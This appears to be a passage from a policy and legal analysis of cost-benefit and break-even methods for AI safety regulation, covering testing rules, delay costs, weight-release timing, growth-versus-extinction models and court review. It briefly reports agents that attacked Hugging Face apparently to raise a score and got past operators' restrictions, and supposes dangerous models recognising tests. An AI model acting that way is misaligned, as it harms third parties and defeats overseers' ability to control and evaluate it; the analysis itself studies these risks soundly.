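The reporting duties that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have taken companies about 5,000 hours a year, which is trivial for firms that spend billions on computing. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that better documentation of how developers manage risk could make AI safer and even lower their costs. If that is right, developers have a reason to improve their documentation without a rule, and the savings belong in the baseline. An agency could count the savings as a benefit of the rule only if it explained why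 companies would not otherwise act in their own interest.

Delaying a model can cost far more than testing it. Suppose a testing requirement costs a developer $20 million in staff and computing and postpones a new model by three months. If the new model is worth $8 billion a year more to its users and owners than the one it replaces, the delay costs $2 billion, a hundred times as much as the tests. The agency should count only the improvement over the old model, because people can keep using the old one in the meantime.

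Some safety measures need not delay new models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking computing power for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers leaves new models on schedule but reduces service from existing ones. In the main scenario, customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service over the 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%.

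Taking the computing power from capability research also imposes costs on customers, because it delays both better models and the computing power freed when the research ends. If that freed computing power could serve customers immediately, the delay is costly, and taking computing power from customers instead costs less. If it could not, slowing the research may cost less. An agency would miss this choice if it compared only "safety" with "no safety".

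### The case that forgone benefits defeat regulation

The legal scholar John McGinnis believes that regulating AI to prevent extinction would do more harm than good. In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) expected AI to help disabled and elderly people, contribute to discoveries that lengthen life, and improve public decisions. He thought its most valuable use might be as a "fire alarm" for dangers from other technologies, such as biotechnology. Slowing AI could therefore make other catastrophes more likely.

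He also thought regulation would fail. AI brings military advantages, so a country that held back its researchers would help the governments that did not. Even within one country, stopping individuals from doing research would be very hard. He considered the fear of extinction overblown because people wrongly assume that a machine with human abilities would also have human malice. He wanted the government to subsidise "friendly" AI, designed not to harm people.

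McGinnis returned to the subject in *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), arguing that regulators could not tell which research was dangerous, partly because the danger was neither imminent nor probable, and that countries could not verify an international ban.

Parts of this argument are weaker now. In 2010 he cited a forecast that computer hardware would match the human brain between 2025 and 2030, so even on his own timetable the danger was not very distant. Regulators can now test finished models for abilities such as copying themselves, so they no longer have to guess which research is dangerous. Verification remains difficult, but Gan cites research suggesting that monitoring chips could reveal large training runs, and that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. It is harder to tell safety research from capability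 research.

McGinnis also had a mistaken, or at least incomplete, idea of what people fear. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed no sign of malice and were apparently only trying to get a better score.

His point about subsidies is stronger. A subsidised developer has no reason to leave the country, and its rivals can use whatever safety methods it publishes. In the displacement formula, *m* would be zero. But a subsidy does not require other developers to use those methods, so it may work best alongside a rule.

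#### How much a delay costs in lives

The forgone benefits are the strongest part of the case because they could include lives saved. *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends faster AI development mainly because it could bring better medicine and greater prosperity to billions of people alive today.

An agency can compare the lives lost by delaying AI-designed treatments directly with the lives a catastrophe would take. Suppose these treatments would prevent 100,000 American deaths a year, and a rule delays them by a year. An agency that counts only the 330 million Americans now alive would find that the rule prevents more expected deaths than it causes if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 100,000 in 330 million, or about 1 in 3,300. The value of a statistical life does not affect the answer, because it multiplies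 both sides of the comparison.

How hard that test is to meet depends on the estimate of the risk. If the chance of extinction from AI this century is 0.38%, as the superforecasters thought, the rule would have to remove about a twelfth of it. If the chance is 3%, as the experts thought, removing a hundredth would be enough. If the delay were one month, the rule would have to remove only a twelfth as much risk in either case.

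Several replies lower the estimate of forgone benefits. *bostrom goes unheard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that too much regulation could leave people poorer and more exposed to other dangers, but argues that those dangers can usually be addressed in other ways, so only the additional help from AI should count. If vaccines and better ventilation would prevent 80% of future pandemic deaths without advanced AI, AI could prevent at most the remaining 20%.

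A rule may also delay only the dangerous uses. For example, researchers could keep using a specialised system that predicts how proteins fold while a developer tests a general-purpose agent. The rule would not delay the specialised system's discoveries, so the agency should not count them as a cost.

The benefits are uncertain too. McGinnis dismissed the risk as improbable but counted on cures and better government that did not yet exist. Lawfare criticises the related view that policymakers should ignore catastrophic AI risks because they are uncertain, and notes that regulators have long had to deal with uncertain risks in other fields. An agency should hold claims about extinction and claims about medical progress to the same standard, whether it requires hard evidence or accepts expert estimates.

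### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones asked how much risk people should accept in exchange for faster growth. He assumed that AI raises consumption every year but also brings a constant annual chance of extinction, and that society can stop using it at any time and keep what it has gained. His later work on safety spending suggested paying far more to reduce AI risk.

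Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

*g* > *δ* × *v*

Here *g* is the annual growth in consumption, *δ* is the annual chance of extinction, and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If growth is 10%, the risk is 1% and a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the right-hand side is 6%. That is less than growth, so society should go ahead. As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose and less use for another dollar. Society should stop when *v* reaches 10.

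How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, the *η* in Weitzman's theorem:

| Risk aversion (*η*) | Years of AI before stopping | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2.4% |

The seemingly reckless result in the first row follows only from assuming that each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing. If *η* is 2, even unlimited wealth would raise wellbeing by just a sixth, so people would refuse any single gamble with more than a 14% chance of extinction. *AI acceleration*, a post in the newsletter Faster, Please!, likewise reports that on Jones's account even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction.

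Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer. The gains and losses are then both measured in years of life, and getting richer does not make the gains less valuable. If AI would double everyone's remaining years, a person who cared only about living longer would accept up to a 50% chance of immediate extinction.

An agency that counts only people now alive keeps remote risks from dominating its analysis, but, as that result shows, it also favours speed, because those are the people who would miss the new treatments. If the agency also counts future generations, extinction is a far greater loss, while a few years' delay harms those generations very little.

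The model treats the risk as fixed, but a safety rule is meant to lower it. Suppose a rule halves *δ* to 0.5% and reduces growth to 9%. Society should then continue until *v* reaches 18. With *η* at 2, that takes about 11 years, people end up 2.7 times as rich as at the start, and the total risk they accept rises slightly, to 5.4%. The rule is worth having because it lets people gain more from AI for each unit of risk, but an agency that judged it only by the total chance of extinction would reject it.

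Delaying AI may also be dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that if the present level of technology carries a risk every year, faster progress can lower the total risk by shortening the time spent at that level. For example, if the annual chance of a devastating engineered pandemic is 0.2% until AI helps build better defences, a five-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk.

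The argument for delay is weaker if building the technology is the main danger, because a slower developer takes the same dangerous steps later. Delay then helps only if people learn something in the meantime. In Gan's race model, slowing down would increase the risk if safety research produced no knowledge. An agency that claims delay as a benefit should say who will use the extra time, and for what.

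### The value of waiting before releasing a model's weights

A developer that sells access to a model on its own servers can withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, so the release cannot be undone. Waiting therefore has a value that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out, because the developer can still release the weights later.

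The 2003 Circular already allows an agency to treat deferral as one of its alternatives. It mentions real options methods, on which Winter and colleagues later wanted fuller guidance, and warns agencies to count the harm from delay too.

Suppose releasing a model's weights now would bring $10 billion in benefits, with a chance *p* of causing $2 trillion in harm. Waiting a year costs $1 billion and reveals for certain whether the model is dangerous. If it is, the developer keeps the weights private. The expected values, in billions of dollars, are:

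- **Release now:** 10 − 2,000*p*
- **Wait a year:** 10(1 − *p*) − 1
- **Never release:** 0

Waiting is better than immediate release when 1,990*p* is greater than 1, or when the risk, *p*, is above about 0.05% (1 in 2,000). An agency that compared only immediate release with a permanent ban would allow release at any risk up to 0.5%. If the risk were between 0.05% and 0.5%, it would approve a release that it should have postponed.

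| Chance of danger (*p*) | Release now | Wait a year | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $9.8 billion | $9.0 billion | Release now |
| 0.1% | $8.0 billion | $9.0 billion | Wait |
| 0.5% | $0 | $8.95 billion | Wait |
| 1% | −$10 billion | $8.9 billion | Wait |

No real test is certain. Suppose it catches a dangerous model with probability *d*, and wrongly flags a safe one with probability *f*. The advantage of waiting, again in billions, becomes:

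1,990*pd* − 10*f*(1 − *p*) − 1

The first term is the harm avoided by catching a dangerous model, and the second is the benefit lost by keeping a safe one private.

| What the test does | Waiting beats immediate release when *p* is above |
|---|---|
| Catches every dangerous model, no false alarms | 0.05% |
| Catches 80%, no false alarms | 0.06% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% of safe models | 0.13% |
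| Catches 50%, wrongly flags 10% of safe models | 0.20% |
| Catches 10%, no false alarms | 0.50% |

A fairly good test is almost as useful as a perfect one. At this price, false alarms matter as much as missed dangers. The test in the last row is worthless because whenever waiting is better than releasing the weights immediately, never releasing them is better still.

A pass is also weaker evidence of safety when the test misses many dangerous models. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous and passes a test that catches half of all dangerous models. The chance that it is dangerous is still about 0.5%, and the expected harm from releasing the weights is slightly more than the $10 billion benefit, so the developer should keep them private even though the model passed. If dangerous models are better than safe ones at recognising tests, the detection rate *d* may be lower than it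 was in trials.

Waiting often costs less than it seems to, because the developer can sell access through its own servers for the year, and people lose only the uses that require their own copy of the model. If this cuts the cost from $1 billion to $300 million, waiting for a perfect test is worthwhile at any risk above 0.015%.

The effect of waiting also depends on rivals. If there is a 90% chance that another company will publish equivalent weights next week, waiting prevents only a tenth of the expected harm and gives up only a tenth of the benefits. The 0.05% threshold therefore stays the same, but the decision matters less. A rule covering both companies would be worth more than a rule covering only one.

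The threshold does change if the first company to release takes most of the market. Tan observes in *The Suicide Region* that standard options theory predicts delay when a technology is this uncertain, yet the United States and China are both accelerating. Tan explains this as a race in which each side fears the other will move first. For a developer that would lose $8 billion in sales by waiting, a year's delay would cost eight times as much as in the example. If those sales go to another American company, most of that may not be a loss to the country. If they go to a foreign one, an agency following the 2003 Circular would have to count lost American profits as a cost, and waiting would be justified only if the risk were higher or the test better.

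## Testing an AI safety rule by break-even analysis, and defending it in court

Suppose Congress authorises a federal agency to make developers test their most capable AI models before release. The agency can estimate what the tests would cost, but it has no reliable figure for how much they would lower the chance of a catastrophe. The 2003 Circular recommends break-even analysis for cases like this.

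This testing rule is invented and its figures are illustrative, except for the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the U.S. Department of Transportation's current $14.2 million.

### The calculation

Required cut in annual probability = annual cost of the rule / loss from the disaster

Suppose the tests cost $2 billion a year, and the disaster they might prevent would kill 10 million Americans. At $14.2 million a life, the loss is $142 trillion. Dividing $2 billion by $142 trillion gives about 1 in 71,000. The rule breaks even if it lowers the annual chance of the disaster by that much, for example from 10 in 71,000 to 9 in 71,000. The cost and the cut in risk occur in the same year, so the agency does not need a discount rate.

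Testing may also delay useful models. If the delay costs Americans $50 billion a year in forgone benefits, the rule's full cost rises from $2 billion to $52 billion a year, and the cut in risk required to break even is 26 times as large.

| Annual cost of the rule | Disaster kills 10 million Americans | Disaster kills all 340 million US residents |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion (tests only) | 1 in 71,000 | 1 in 2.4 million |
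| $52 billion (tests and delay) | 1 in 2,730 | 1 in 93,000 |

The agency should therefore put more work into estimating the delay than into estimating the testing bill. Doubling the cost of the tests from $2 billion to $4 billion only moves the threshold from 1 in 2,730 to about 1 in 2,630. The doubts about multiplying a VSL by a whole population also apply to these thresholds, but the agency can show how much they matter. For example, halving the VSL doubles the required cut in risk, from 1 in 71,000 to 1 in 35,500.

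The agency should also calculate a separate threshold for each addition to the rule. Suppose a basic set of tests would cost $500 million and cut the annual risk by 1 in 60,000, while the full $2 billion set would cut it by 1 in 55,000. The full set exceeds its threshold of 1 in 71,000, but the extra $1.5 billion buys a further cut of only 1 in 660,000, worth about $215 million.

### Whether the tests could achieve the cut

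A threshold is a condition, and an agency that reports "1 in 71,000" has not shown that testing lowers the risk at all. It can start by asking what share of the total risk the tests would have to remove. If the risk is constant, the 2022 tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 work out at about 1 in 20,000 a year for the superforecasters and 1 in 2,600 for the experts. For a disaster that kills everyone, the rule would have to remove these shares:

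| Annual cost of the rule | If the superforecasters are right | If the experts are right |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| $52 billion | 22% | 3% |

Which group the agency believes matters a great deal if testing causes a costly delay, but not if the delay is small. With a small delay, the tests have to remove less than a hundredth of the risk to justify their cost, even using the superforecasters' figure.

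The agency then has to explain how the tests would remove that share. Suppose the rule covers developers who account for 60% of the risk, the tests catch 30% of dangerous models, and developers fix or withhold half of the models caught. The rule then removes 9% of the risk (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5). With the delay included, that is enough to break even on the experts' forecast but not on the superforecasters'. All three inputs are guesses here, but researchers can study detection rates and the agency can ask developers what they did after their models failed earlier tests, while nobody can study the 1 in 71,000 figure directly.

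### Homeland Security's terrorism rules

The Department of Homeland Security has faced a similar problem since its creation after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It could estimate what a bombing would cost but not how likely one was or how much a new rule would help.

For some years the Department of Homeland Security did little analysis. Farrow and Shapiro (2009) found that security rules had been largely exempt from the usual benefit-cost analysis, partly because the probabilities were poorly understood. *Homeland Security and Regulatory Analysis*, a study of the department's first five years, counted thirteen economically significant rules that together cost at least $4 billion a year, and judged most of their analyses "seriously incomplete". OIRA did not insist on much more. According to the Center for Effective Government's *Industry Costs Pitted Against Public Needs in Homeland Security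 Policy*, John Graham said as he was leaving OIRA that homeland security rules would face a "more practical and 'soft' test".

Break-even analysis became the department's usual answer. Sunstein's *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) collects examples from across the government, including the first two rules below. The third is the Transportation Security Administration's final rule on airport body scanners, *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016).

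| Rule | Annual cost | Loss from one attack | Breaks even if it prevents one attack every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic readers for port workers' identity cards (proposed 2013) | $26.5 million | $3.5 billion | 130.9 years |
| Controls on ammonium nitrate (proposed 2011) | $95.5 million | $1.35 billion | 14.1 years |
| Airport body scanners (final 2016) | About $205 million | About $1.1 billion to $4.8 billion, depending on the aircraft | 5.25 to 23.5 years |

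The department used the same formula as for the AI rule, turned upside down. Dividing the loss by the annual cost gives a number of years, and preventing one attack every 14.1 years means cutting the annual chance by about 7%. (The losses for the scanners are what the agency's costs and intervals imply.)

The department used the 1995 bombing of the federal building in Oklahoma City as its model attack for ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can be made into an explosive. It valued the 168 deaths at $6 million each, or about $1 billion in total, and added direct costs such as replacing the building.

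#### How the scanner analysis came about

TSA began installing scanners in 2008. In 2011 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered the agency to take public comments on them, and in 2013 TSA published a proposal with no break-even analysis. It added one to the final rule after commenters complained that it had not justified the cost. By then about 793 machines were in place, and most of the ten years of spending covered by the analysis had already happened. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that often criticises regulation, had described the earlier analysis in a comment as an attempt to justify a choice TSA had already made.

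Commenters also asked how much the scanners reduced the chance of a successful attack, which the break-even figure does not show. TSA replied that its information on how well its screening works was classified. One commenter pointed out that academics had published a risk-reduction analysis of the scanners in a peer-reviewed journal without revealing secrets. TSA said it had reviewed other studies, but it did not publish its own estimate.

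In calculating its thresholds, TSA counted only the direct losses from an attack, which made the scanners look worse, and put no dollar value on passengers' privacy, which made them look better.

### The complaint that almost anything passes

When the possible loss is big enough, the risk reduction needed to break even becomes so small that nobody can show a measure falls short of it. If an agency spent $2 million a year on leaflets about AI safety, it would break even by cutting the annual chance of a disaster that killed every American by 1 in 2.4 billion, and no experiment could prove that the leaflets do less than that.

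This complaint fits AI better than it fits the terrorism rules, because an AI regulator has no record comparable to that of past terrorist attacks to check its threshold against. To break even, the scanners had to cut the annual number of successful attacks by between 0.04 and 0.19. One commenter compared that with the record and counted only two bombings in twelve years that scanners might have prevented. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) called on the government to go further and apply conventional risk and benefit-cost methods to security spending, as the 9/11 Commission had asked it to.

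Sunstein, who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, is the best-known defender of break-even analysis. The most extreme version of the complaint against it is that an agency with no idea of a rule's benefits might as well flip a coin until it learns more. Sunstein says this objection has "considerable force", but he replies that some decisions really are hard and that the method at least identifies the missing information. If an agency says "this rule is worthwhile if it prevents one attack every 14 years", others can challenge that statement now and check it later. Sunstein also maintains that the method, though it falls short of a full benefit-cost analysis, still tests whether a measure would make people better off.

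He also rejects the opposite rule, under which an agency could not act until it had proved the benefits. People buy insurance without knowing the chance of a fire, and an agency that always waited for proof could miss very large benefits.

Sunstein thinks break-even analysis works best when the agency can estimate a lower or upper limit on the benefits. In 2012 the Justice Department calculated that its rules against sexual abuse in prisons, which cost about $470 million a year, would break even if they protected 1,671 people a year, less than 1% of the victims. Sunstein finds this broadly reasonable, but says the department should have explained why it expected the rules to protect at least that many. An AI regulator should likewise explain to the public why it expects its rule to prevent enough harm to break even.

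He also warns against dividing a cost into tiny units. The Justice Department once reported that part of a rule on wheelchair access to toilets would break even if users valued it at $2.20 a visit. Someone who makes 600 visits a year at work would have to value that access at $1,320 a year. Similarly, the AI testing rule's cost sounds small at about $6 a year per American, but it totals $2 billion a year for the country.

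Sunstein's hardest case is a rule against a financial meltdown, which resembles AI more closely than a car bomb does. The rule might cost up to $5 billion, and estimates of the loss from a meltdown run from $150 billion to $51 trillion. At the low estimate, the rule must cut the chance of a meltdown by 1 in 30 to break even, which Sunstein thinks is a lot to expect of a single rule. At the high estimate, a cut of 1 in 10,200 is enough. He admits that in some such cases no break-even analysis may be possible, and that regulators may simply have to pick.

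#### Farber's doubts about the limits

Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, replies that an agency too uncertain to estimate a risk may also be too uncertain to put bounds on it. Officials have a poor record of judging which disasters are plausible. His examples are the use of airliners as weapons, the tsunami that led to reactor meltdowns, and the difficulty poor residents had in leaving New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina. Groups that discourage dissent tend to dismiss unlikely disasters, and years without an accident make officials overconfident. He adds that OIRA's staff are prone to the same failings as the agencies they review.

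His most useful point for AI is that agencies should compare the break-even threshold with the average risk reduction, and should not drop a less likely possibility because it is hard to defend. Suppose there is a 90% chance that testing cuts the annual risk by only 1 in a million, and a 10% chance that it cuts it by 1 in 5,000. The average cut is about 1 in 48,000, which exceeds the threshold of 1 in 71,000, so the rule is worth having. An official who asked only whether the rule would probably reach the threshold would answer no and reject it.

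Farber concludes that the case for the method remains unproven, and wants it compared with both more formal techniques and plain written analysis. For the AI rule, the threshold seems worth calculating because it takes little work and shows how much depends on delay. But evidence about what the tests do, not the threshold, has to settle the argument, because an opponent can use the same calculation against the rule. The opponent could claim that testing would drive developers abroad and so raise the annual risk by 1 in 71,000. An increase that size would cancel the rule's whole benefit at break-even, and the agency could not disprove the claim either.

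### What judges look for

Developers could ask a federal court to strike down the testing rule. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts must set aside any agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful. Judges ask whether the agency considered the relevant factors and rationally connected its choice to the facts it found, but they are not supposed to consider whether they would have made the same choice.

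Sunstein distinguishes whether agencies should produce benefit-cost analyses from whether courts should require and review them. Courts generally require an analysis only when a statute does. But the D.C. Circuit said in *National Association of Home Builders v. EPA* (2012) that if an agency relies on one, a serious flaw in it can invalidate the rule.

*Loper Bright* does not change this part of the law much, because judges still defer to agencies' findings of fact and choices of policy.

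Judges can be very deferential when an agency cites security. In *Competitive Enterprise Institute, et al., v. DHS* (D.C. Cir. 2017), the challengers argued that TSA had not shown scanners to be the best way to screen passengers. They also argued that TSA had not properly addressed the risk that people who avoided the scanners might drive instead, which is more dangerous than flying. The court rejected the challenge in a short unpublished memorandum, deferring to TSA on national security. It did not mention the break-even analysis, so the court did not endorse the method.

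### Baltimore Gas and a risk of zero

An agency that wants to leave AI catastrophe out of its analysis would probably cite the Supreme Court's decision in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1983). Federal law required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider the environmental effects of each nuclear power plant it licensed, and the plants would produce waste that stays dangerous for a very long time. The Commission put the standard effects of producing and disposing of nuclear fuel in a table for its licensing boards. In the table, it assumed that waste buried in salt deposits would release nothing harmful after the repository closed.

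The Commission admitted that it could not be sure water would stay out after an earthquake, a meteor strike or digging by people who did not know what lay below. It called the evidence that it could find a suitable site "tentative but favorable". The D.C. Circuit held that the Commission had acted unlawfully, because a value of zero kept this uncertainty from affecting any licence. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0.

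Justice O'Connor gave three reasons for accepting the zero:

- The Commission had adopted it for a limited purpose. It was choosing a figure for individual licences, while separate programmes dealt with how and where to store the waste.
- The zero was one line in a cautious table. Elsewhere the Commission had assumed that all the radioactive gases in spent fuel would escape before the repository closed, which overstated the harm.
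- The Commission was making predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science", where courts should be at their most deferential.

Phillips-Robins cites the Court's willingness to let agencies round small risks down to zero as an example of how government neglects catastrophe. The decision is narrower than that may suggest, because the Court allowed a zero that the Commission had explained, not the omission of a risk. The Commission had studied the danger, published the uncertainties and modelled what would happen if the repository leaked, and its staff had found the likely consequences small. Nobody seriously disputed that a safe repository was the more probable outcome. The Court also agreed that an agency must factor all significant environmental risks into its decisions.

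### Rulings against ignored and invented benefits

Other courts have rejected a value of zero when the agency could not explain it. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), the Ninth Circuit reviewed fuel-economy standards for light trucks. The agency had put no value on cutting carbon dioxide emissions because published estimates varied widely. The court said the value was certainly not zero despite that range, and noted that the agency had put figures on other uncertain effects. In *Public Citizen v. FMCSA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit criticised an analysis of truck drivers' hours that ignored how long a driver had already been at the wheel, and said that doubt about the size of an effect does not justify leaving it out.

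Courts have been equally strict about benefits that lack sufficient evidence. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that helped shareholders nominate company directors. The court found that the agency had relied on weak studies and dismissed contrary ones when it claimed that the rule would improve companies' performance. Sunstein mentions the case as one reason financial regulators feel pressure to quantify benefits that may be impossible to quantify.

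The Fifth Circuit considered unquantified benefits in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), when it overturned most of a ban on asbestos products. The Environmental Protection Agency had counted lives saved only up to 2000, then cited uncounted lives saved later to help justify very high costs. The court accepted that unquantified benefits can decide a close case, but not that they can make up for a huge gap between costs and quantified benefits. The statute in that case demanded stronger evidence than ordinary review does, so another court might be more lenient.

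### Defending the testing rule

A break-even calculation alone would probably not be enough to defend the AI rule in court. Judges look for a connection between the facts the agency found and its choice. The calculation shows that the rule is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by 1 in 71,000, but it doesn't establish that the rule would do so. Developers would compare the AI rule to the shareholder rule in *Business Roundtable* and argue that the agency invented the benefit.

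The agency would have a much stronger case if it could document instances in which a developer changed or withheld a model after tests revealed a dangerous ability. It could cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to show that agents sometimes get past their operators' restrictions, but the attack would not show that testing would have stopped them. It could also present the expert forecasts, including the low ones, and explain why it expects the tests to remove the necessary share of the risk. It could then answer the comments about delay and about work moving abroad. It would rely on the deference that courts give under *Baltimore Gas* to predictions at the frontiers of science for the steps that nobody can measure. An agency with its own AI researchers would have a better claim to that deference.

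The break-even analysis should also count the rule's ordinary benefits. If testing prevented $1.5 billion a year in losses from fraud and hacking, for which companies have records, only $500 million of the annual cost would have to be justified by reducing the risk of catastrophe, and the break-even threshold would fall to 1 in 284,000. In the terms of *Corrosion Proof Fittings*, the unmeasured benefit would then close a modest gap between the rule's cost and its measured benefits instead of having to justify the whole rule.

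Secret evidence would make the rule harder to defend. TSA could keep its evidence classified and still win, but a court might trust a consumer-protection agency less. If the best evidence is in developers' confidential test results, the agency may have to publish summaries detailed enough for the public to criticise.

### Repealing the rule without mentioning catastrophe

Suppose a later administration repeals the testing rule. Its analysis reports savings of $2 billion a year plus $50 billion from faster releases, and does not mention catastrophe. Courts would review the repeal the same way as the original rule, as the Supreme Court established in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In that case, the government had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because carmakers planned to comply with belts that people could easily detach. The Court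 found the repeal arbitrary, partly because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. It added that an agency cannot justify a repeal just by saying that the rule's benefits are uncertain. The agency must explain the available evidence, and usually also why it is repealing the rule before looking for more.

A repeal that ignored the testing rule's main purpose would therefore be highly vulnerable in court. *Baltimore Gas* would not help the agency much, because the agency would have neither disclosed the missing risk nor offset it with a cautious overestimate elsewhere in its analysis. The agency would also have to address its own earlier findings. Under *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), an agency may change its policy without proving that the new one is better, but it must give a fuller explanation when it contradicts facts it previously relied on.

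The agency could probably fix the repeal by discussing the risk. By the same break-even formula, a repeal that saves $52 billion a year is worthwhile if it raises the annual chance of a disaster that kills 10 million Americans by less than 1 in 2,730. The agency could describe the forecasts, explain why it thinks voluntary testing would keep the increase below that figure, and admit what it does not know. A court that found this reasoning coherent would probably accept it, even if the judges thought the repeal unwise.

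Developers can easily challenge an AI safety rule that costs them money, but people who sue over its repeal must show that the repeal is likely to harm them. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the D.C. Circuit let an environmental group sue over a lifetime skin-cancer risk of about 1 in 200,000, because the group had nearly half a million members and a few of them would probably fall ill. That reasoning does not carry over to an AI catastrophe, which would harm many members at once. However large the group, the chance that at least one member is harmed cannot exceed the chance of the catastrophe.

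An administration can also avoid most of this review by leaving a rule in place but not enforcing it, because courts rarely examine an agency's decision not to enforce. The Commerce Department did this with the AI Diffusion Rule.
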